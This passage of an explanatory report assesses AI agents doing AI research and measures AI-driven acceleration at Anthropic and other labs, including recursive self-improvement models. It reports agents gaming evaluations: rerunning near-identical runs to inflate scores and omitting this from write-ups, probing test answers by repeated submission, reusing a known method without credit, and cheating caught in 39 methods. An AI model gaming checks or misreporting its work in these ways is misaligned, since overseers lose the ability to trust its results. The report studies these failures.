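On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. If the baseline had scored 50 and SDPO 60, Sol's method would have scored 53.5. But it also slowed training considerably. At similar training times, and without the improvements that broke the terms of the task, it achieved 15% of the gain, or a score of 51.5 in the example. Even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, according to Owen and Bye.

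Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. The transcripts show that both recognised what this would do. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The agents therefore failed at interpreting results as well as inventing methods, and people had to check every claim. A company that trusted the write-ups could have adopted a useless method.

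Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished, and their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the source. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the difficulty was also in carrying out a known idea well, not just in coming up with one.

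SDPO is only one method, and another might have been easier to find. An earlier benchmark, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), withheld the methods of five published papers and tested whether an agent running on GPT-5 could beat the baselines. It found a sharp gap between what the agent could do and what it did reliably.

### Two research questions without a score

Much research has no fixed metric to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. They then asked an author of each paper to grade the agent's version like a conference submission, a method they call *shadow evaluation*. One question was about language models' personas and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has shifted away from what the model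 expects.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and the open web. They did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the project's 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would instead get stuck in a loop of errors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' starting ideas resembled the authors' own first approaches. The main problem was that the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drew conclusions too early. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal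 would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the agents were still working. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and never rethought the basic approach. Each finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues record three human interventions: a repair to the scaffold, a 24-hour extension and a request to make the papers easier to read. All three helped the agents, so they can't explain the rejections. The graders may have been biased, because they knew an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The sample was also very small, with only two questions. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold produced nearly all the same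 failures.

Unlike Epoch AI's models, these agents did no significant reward hacking. They began with attractive claims and dropped those the evidence contradicted. One possible reason is that they had no numerical score to inflate.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong project

The strongest result in favour of autonomous research comes from a problem with a clear score. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels, mistakes included. The arrangement stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovers:

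gap recovered = (strong model trained with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one would get 80% when trained on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

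The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the test as often as they liked, and some exploited this. An agent could change its prediction for one example, see whether the score rose, and learn the correct answer. Others kept retraining with new random seeds and built on the luckiest result. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks.

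New datasets are a fairer test. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another worked only on mathematics. The team then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production system, using a method that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the model's judgements was too crude, so the trial doesn't prove that the method fails at that scale.

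Anthropic says that setting the direction was the only meaningful human role in this project, but people also chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and removed shortcuts from the data. They gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely worded direction to explore. When the agents had to choose their own directions, most of them crowded into a few approaches, progress was slower and the final score was lower. The human choice of directions therefore affected the outcome, which makes the gain assisted at that step.

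### Removing the human ideas

Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a similar human contribution directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, which ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.8, had to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small models. In 30 runs, the agents started from an idea written by an experienced researcher, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

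This is the best evidence so far that agents can take over the choice of ideas when there is a good way to score the results. Human ideas still influenced the agents, because every run began with a survey of the published literature. For each fault, the agents mostly followed the dominant approach in that literature. For flattery, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a published technique.

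The choice of metric mattered more. People had selected three to five benchmarks for each fault, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents never saw. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvements did not carry over, so the result depended on the human decision to use several.

The same study compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

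In another test, closer to self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised that version's score on an audit of ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method, so people had settled much of the approach in advance.

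### Choosing the next step

Between the initial idea and the final interpretation, a researcher makes many smaller decisions about what to try next. Anthropic examined 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude, recorded between January and March 2026, at which the researcher had taken a detour. It gave various models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's actual step. It judged Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

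The detours were by definition moments when the person had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that every decision were of one of these two kinds, and that detours made up a share f of the total. The model would then win this share of all comparisons:

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

That reaches one half only if f is about 0.68, so researchers' choices would still win more often overall unless they take a detour in more than two-thirds of their decisions. The study is better evidence of progress between models than of parity with people. Even the progress is somewhat uncertain, because nobody carried out the models' suggestions to see whether they would have worked.

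A model that wins only some of these comparisons could still be useful as an adviser. A researcher who can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones can use the good ones to avoid some wasted work. That would be an assisted gain. The same scores would be less reassuring for an agent that has to follow its own suggestions for a week, with no researcher to reject the bad ones.

### What would establish autonomy

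Consider an invented case. A company announces that its agent "autonomously" discovered a faster attention operator, with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. The agent worked on networks of 100 million parameters, and the company then confirmed the gain at 3 billion. Its internal records show who did what:

| Decision | What happened |
|---|---|
| Problem | An engineer asked for cheaper attention on long texts |
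| Metric | The engineer chose prediction error at a fixed amount of compute |
| Idea | The agent proposed 60 operators |
| Implementation | The agent wrote and debugged all the code |
| Experiments | The agent chose them, but on the second day the engineer told it to drop sparse attention |
| Interpretation | The agent ranked the operators and explained the ranking |
| Adoption | A team chose the third-ranked operator because it suited the company's chips |

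Outsiders can't fill in such a table without complete logs of human messages. These should include the first prompt, any reading list, every later hint and every change people made to the scaffold. Prime Intellect, a company that ran agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, published its agents' traces and notes, along with a record of each run. It also disclosed that the agents knew a better method existed. That is a substantial hint, because it gives an agent a reason to keep looking after many failures.

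OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to assess. The company reported that Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from what The Decoder calls "a fairly underspecified prompt". The word "fairly" leaves it unclear which choices the prompt had already specified. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models doesn't mention this work.

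Logs record what people contributed, but finding out whether it mattered requires rerunning the project without it. In the invented case, the company could repeat the search with and without the instruction to drop sparse attention. If 6 of 10 runs with the instruction and 2 of 10 without it found an operator with a gain of at least 1.2, 20 runs wouldn't be enough, because a difference at least that large in favor of the instruction would occur about 8% of the time even if the instruction had no effect. A result of 18 of 30 against 6 of 30 would be very unlikely to occur by chance, and would be clear evidence that the gain depended on the engineer's advice.

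A fair comparison of assisted and autonomous runs has to keep everything but the assistance the same. *PaperClaw* (2026) describes an autonomous run and a human-guided run of the same research system that both scored 7.0, but on different topics. One topic may have been easier, so the equal scores are weak evidence about the value of the guidance.

The engineer's choice of problem is harder to remove, because an agent needs some goal. The company could give the agent a broader goal, such as making the next model cheaper to train, and see whether it works on attention without being told to. If it works on the learning rate instead, the engineer's choice was essential to the discovery.

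A *human-only comparison with the same compute* measures how much the AI added. Suppose that engineers without agents receive the same GPUs for the same number of hours and find an operator with a gain of 1.20. The agent's advantage in quality would be small, even if it had worked entirely alone. The agent might still have saved months of work, so the company should also report the engineers' hours. If the engineers had received less compute than the agent, their lower score could have come from testing fewer designs.

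*Counting the discarded runs* can also change the assessment. If the company started 40 searches and announced only the one that succeeded, a success takes about 40 times the resources that the announcement suggests. It also matters who chose that search. A rule fixed in advance could leave the selection to the software, but a person who picks the most promising of 40 results has influenced the outcome. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set a good example by reporting on all 1,601 methods their agents tried, including 39 in which they caught the agents cheating.

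If all these tests came out as described, the agent in the invented case would deserve credit for the ideas and the code. The gain as a whole would still be assisted, because people chose the problem and the metric, ruled out one line of experiments, and overrode the agent's ranking.

### A small residue or the decisive part

People at AI companies disagree less about what humans still do than about how much it matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Counted in hours or lines of code, that is a small part of the work. (Google DeepMind's count of the code changes that people steer or contribute to gives a much larger human share.)

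Anthropic argues that the remaining part, choosing research directions, may matter less than it seems. New ideas on the scale of the transformer are years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Agents already do this work well. Even if they never learn to choose good directions, each researcher can now steer far more projects than before. Models may also acquire good research judgement, often called *research taste*, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked.

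Wen and colleagues go further and question whether taste is necessary. If only the final score counts, trying many different ideas may work as well as recognising the best one in advance. Their agents succeeded with several directions the researchers had expected to fail. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark treats choosing the direction as the last meaningful human role in that project and asks when machines will take it over.

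The opposing view is that a quick decision can determine whether the rest of the work has any value. In the shadow evaluations, the agents did all the engineering, and the result was two rejected papers. A few hours of better judgement about datasets and dead ends might have helped more than days of further experiments. Trying more ideas is also a poor substitute for judgement when each trial is a large training run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner could test hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes on one GPU.

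Chen and colleagues split "choosing a direction" into two problems, telling whether a proposed direction is working and deciding what deserves evaluation. Better automatic evaluators could solve the first problem but don't help with the second. The April and August experiments made progress on the first, but people had already settled the second when they chose the tasks and benchmarks.

Which view is right depends on how much of AI development resembles each kind of experiment, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it depends on open-ended questions. If most of it consists of improving well-chosen scores, the human share of the work could shrink quickly. Otherwise, human judgement could become the kind of bottleneck that growth models of AI progress try to represent.

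Architecture design has both assisted and autonomous elements. People choose a test on small networks, and agents can then search for designs that do well on it. In the work on Composer, a poor choice of test led to a design that was barely better at full size. An agent that only optimises its score would have no reason to question the test.

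## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

If AI systems do a substantial part of AI research, the companies that use them should be improving their models faster than before. The evidence consists of counts of the code that engineers produce, researchers' estimates of how much more they get done, and the rate at which new models improve on old ones. Only the last of these measures progress in AI, because a company can write far more code without getting a better model any sooner.

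### Code counts and staff polls at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because the attribution software misses some of Claude's lines and some of the remaining lines are auto-generated rather than written by people. Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of their quality. Some of the code also did work that would not otherwise have been done. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge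 estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic would probably never have given anyone that long, so the project didn't save four years of work.

Many staff think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and is now about as good. Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another Claude model judged whether it had succeeded. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review has become a bottleneck.

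In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That condition sensibly leaves out extra jobs like the 800 fixes. But people are bad at estimating this. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, recalls an earlier METR trial in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. (Part of the slowdown came from inexperience with the tools, which is less of a problem at Anthropic.)

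METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey on similar grounds in May 2026. Anthropic had cited the survey in a risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Polling 130 people addresses the sample size but not the tendency to overestimate.

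Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if its employees got four hours of work done in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Greenblatt's own estimate as about 1.6-fold.

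### What eight times the code implies

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa estimates what eight times the code would do for the whole job with a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

Here a is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 8 and leaves the other work unchanged, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

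The formula also makes an assumption about how well code can replace other work, such as planning. Kwa varied this assumption, and the result hardly changed. If code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers soon have all the code they can use and turn to other work. AI would then have to make coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. They would spend 17% of their time on code, and output would grow by a factor of 2.75. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), they would spend 83% of their time on it, AI would need to make coding only 4.8 times as fast, and output would grow by a factor of 2.91.

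It matters more whether a line of code is still worth as much as before. In METR's trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle value of 1.83, eight times as many lines is equivalent to only 4.4 times as much code, and output grows by a factor of 2.1. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush considers a case in which AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Useful code would then grow by a factor of 2.7, and output by a factor of only 1.6.

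Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent rise, because AI probably already wrote most of the code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. One quarter later, it was 5.8 times the old level. Kwa's central estimate is about a 2.5-fold gain per researcher. The gain could be higher, because the calculation leaves out AI's help with anything except code.

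Research also needs chips to run experiments on, and AI assistance doesn't supply any. Kwa therefore cites Greenblatt's suggestion to estimate the gain in a company's research speed by raising the gain in its researchers' output to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold gain in output then becomes a 1.77-fold gain in research speed, and doubling research speed would take about a 3.5-fold gain in output. This helps explain how Anthropic could publish such large figures for code while stating in April that the effect of AI on its progress was "well short of" a doubling.

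### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress by the models themselves. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

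METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so that models that took different tests can be compared. The data included unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each of these by the day it became available to most employees. That is the right date for studying self-improvement because a model can start helping with its successor long before its public release. METR had the scores but did not test the unreleased models itself.

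Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier. METR's 95% interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own figures suggest, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

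Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The restriction to well-specified tasks is important. Later in November, METR published an update to a different measure, the length of task that models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one of the new tasks, in which models had to design evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

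### How METR credited the speed-up to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about 20% without AI.

The argument that AI sped up research rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks other non-AI factors probably played a large role in late 2025 but had become less important by October 2026. In interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it was due to AI.

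The rest of the case is mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said these details could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

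In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives a way to check whether the figures fit together. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms and architecture. Suppose compute and efficiency used to contribute equally to progress, one unit each per year. If compute still contributes one unit, efficiency must grow three times as fast, contributing three units, for the total to double from two to four.

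If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding such improvements, and only labour has grown, labour has to grow ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's own range is four to nine, and she raises her guess to about ten because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. This is close to the result of informal Slack polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

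A tenfold gain in labour is far above Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain for the spring. Better models and help with work other than coding may explain part of the difference. But under the same assumptions, a 2.5-fold gain in labour would raise the overall pace by only about 30%. Kwa's estimate and METR's can both be right only if AI assistance improved greatly in a few months, or if compute limits research much less than Cotra assumes.

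### Other causes of a faster trend

In spring 2026, when Mythos Preview seemed to show six months of progress in two months, Todd suggested two explanations that don't involve AI-assisted research. Anthropic might have done an unusually large training run that it couldn't keep repeating, or it might have been catching up after a slow period. A single large run now looks less likely, because the newer, unreleased models also scored well and METR ruled out compute growth as the cause. Catching up remains possible, and a slow period before late 2025 would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

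dprkay replotted METR's data and found that a one-time jump with Mythos also fits well, provided that the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the old one. This leaves a real acceleration, but a smaller one.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that started that year and now covers METR's assessment, offers a more serious alternative, which is that Anthropic might have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic's rate of improvement didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the idea that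 reasoning training can speed up progress. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

The slope of the index can't show which of the two explanations is right, because OpenAI's pace stayed high after its change of method, and Anthropic's would also stay high if AI assistance were the cause. It would help to know how Anthropic found each recent improvement, and whether it could have tested as many ideas without AI. METR may have seen evidence of this kind, but the public version doesn't include enough for outsiders to decide.

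### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about itself in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

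Google DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 80% are compatible because they measure different things. Google DeepMind counts changes in which a person took any part, while Anthropic counts lines that Claude wrote. If an engineer describes a change and Claude writes all 200 lines of it, the change counts toward both figures. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work, so its share of changes with human involvement could be just as high.

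The findings on the pace of progress are harder to reconcile, but they concern different companies and use different indexes. Anthropic may have gained more from AI, or from a change in training methods. The measurements are also too imprecise to show a firm conflict. METR's lowest estimate is 1.1, and a speed-up that small would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend in a handful of models. Scoring both companies' internal models on the same benchmarks and dating them in the same way would allow a much better comparison.

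A steady pace doesn't show that AI contributes nothing either. If improvements get harder to find, a company needs growing research effort just to maintain its pace, and AI may be supplying part of that effort. This could partly explain why Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, described AI's role differently soon after the October report. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He meant AI helping to build its successors, which doesn't require each generation to be better than the last at building the next. The News International's headline, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), refers to how often models come out, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster per year if each step is smaller. Even so, "a major factor"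 suggests a larger role for AI than the October report did.

### When a company's own threshold applies

These measurements have consequences under the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each define a level of AI-accelerated research at which the company should take extra precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took its current form in July 2026. The versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework discussed below are from 2025.

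| Policy | Thresholds for AI-accelerated research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024. Critical: AI fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
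| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration: AI has made AI progress substantially faster than it used to be. Automation: AI can do all the work of any team improving AI at Google, at a similar cost |

Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to compare with a measurement, but METR's estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has reached it. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much as its baseline. If Anthropic had a faster period earlier, its pace could be double METR's baseline and still fall short of the threshold.

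In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it described a factor above 2 as plausible. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

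In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra judged from METR's assessment that Anthropic already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The declaration is therefore a forecast, which the policy allows, and not a new measurement of AI doubling the pace. It is still a reason to start the precautions early.

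### Architecture and kernels inside the totals

None of the published figures measures work on architectures or kernels separately. Anthropic's count of merged code covers everything from training software to products. A redesigned settings page might add thousands of lines to that count, compared with a few hundred for a new attention operator.

A score on an index of model capability can rise for even more reasons, such as cleaner data, longer reinforcement learning, a better architecture, or more computation on the same data. METR's finding about compute rules out only one of these. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received, which included separate measures for pretraining and reinforcement learning. But METR's public version gives no acceleration figure for any single stage of training, and Anthropic redacted the estimates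 of algorithmic progress. This is unsurprising, because competitors could use a detailed account of which changes worked.

How a company measures compute also determines whether a faster kernel counts as algorithmic progress. Suppose a faster kernel lets the same chips do 10% more training in a month. If the company measures compute by the arithmetic performed, it will record 10% more compute and no algorithmic progress from the kernel. If it measures compute in chip-hours, it will record the gain as better software. An AI system's work on kernels could therefore be valuable but missing from a study that removes the effect of compute.

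The fixed test in which Claude speeds up code for training a small model isolates a task close to kernel work, but Anthropic warns against reading its result as a real-world training speed-up. The best public figure for a frontier model is still AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. No equivalent public figure exists for architectural changes. To produce one, a company would have to train models with and without each recent architectural change, calculate the compute-equivalent gains, and record whether a person or an AI system proposed each change.

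## How fast progress could become if AI improves its own design

The doubling in the pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic could be the start of a runaway acceleration or a one-time increase to a new steady pace. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Improvements to kernels are limited in a way that improvements to architectures are not, because a faster kernel can save at most the time the old one takes.

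### The limit on speeding up one part

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the running time of a job after one part of it has become faster:

T′/T = (1 − f) + f/s

AlphaEvolve made a kernel used to train Gemini 1.23 times as fast, which cut total training time by 1%. The kernel had therefore taken about 5% of the original training time, or 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23). Even if the kernel took no time, training would still need 94.7% of the original time, so it would be only 1.06 times as fast.

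The same arithmetic applies to research work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an Anthropic measurement of the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% took people no time and AI didn't help with the rest, the work would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Under the same assumptions, it would go 10 times as fast at 90% and 100 times as fast at 99%, so automating the last few per cent would speed up the work far more than automating the first quarter.

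The chip also limits how much faster a kernel can become. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of a kernel running at 50% efficiency, which can improve by at most a factor of two. In the SLAI T-Rex project, an agent helped raise the useful share of the Ascend chips' capacity to 34.22%, after which better code could increase speed by at most a factor of 2.9.

A new architecture can reduce the arithmetic the job requires, so the chip's top speed does not limit its gains. According to the same paper, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That figure also includes better optimisers and other changes, but no kernel could have produced a gain that large on a fixed chip. Gains from architecture must have a limit too, since no network can learn from nothing, but nobody knows what it is.

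Unfortunately for anyone hoping for fast progress, AI is likely to help most with the kind of work that has the lower ceiling. The paper expects larger boosts where checking is cheap, as it is for kernels. It gives a simple formula for what happens when AI improves only one of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 1, A is 0.5. Making the second process 100 times as efficient nearly doubles A, to 0.99, but a further 100-fold improvement adds only 1%. This "growth spurt" ends unless AI starts to improve the first process as well.

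### A model in which progress feeds on itself

To study the feedback, economists use a model that they developed for inventions in general:

Ȧ/A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computation. Ȧ/A is the growth rate of A, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the benefit of extra researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is lower if people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once A has doubled.

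With human researchers, A grows steadily only if companies keep hiring. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

Ȧ/A = θ k^λ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as A rises, while if λ is smaller, growth slows. Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r exceeds 1.

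Chan and colleagues work through a case above 1. They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. For a case below 1, take λ as 0.825 and β as 1, so that each doubling takes 13% longer than the last:

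| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.825 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.3 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 11.9 months |
| All nine | 17 months | 69 months |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient in both cases. In the first, progress becomes more than ten times as fast, so what first took a year takes about five weeks. In the second, progress slows to about a third of its original pace, but a 512-fold gain in under six years would still be dramatic.

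The value of r determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on λ − β. If r stayed at 1.39 but λ were 0.5 instead of 1.40, a tenfold rise in pace would take about 44 months instead of 17. The difference matters because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas models of this kind usually set λ at 1 or below.

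Chan and colleagues' example starts from today's pace, but full automation might begin with a jump in pace. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a researcher's day of work takes 500,000 tokens, that would match the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The calculation assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current systems do.

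### Estimates of r

Historical growth rates give an estimate of r. If A and R both grow steadily, then R^λ must grow at the same rate as A^β, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. If efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found an r of 0.825 for computer chess, the field with the best data. Their 90% intervals for four other kinds of software were much wider: 0.82 to 2.42 for computer vision, 0.46 to 3.67 for the amount of experience that reinforcement learning needs, 1.28 to 6.90 for programs that solve logic problems, and 0.25 to 3.10 for linear programming. Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, summarises the same work as finding returns of about 1.25, which is above the threshold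 of 1, while the chess estimate is below it.

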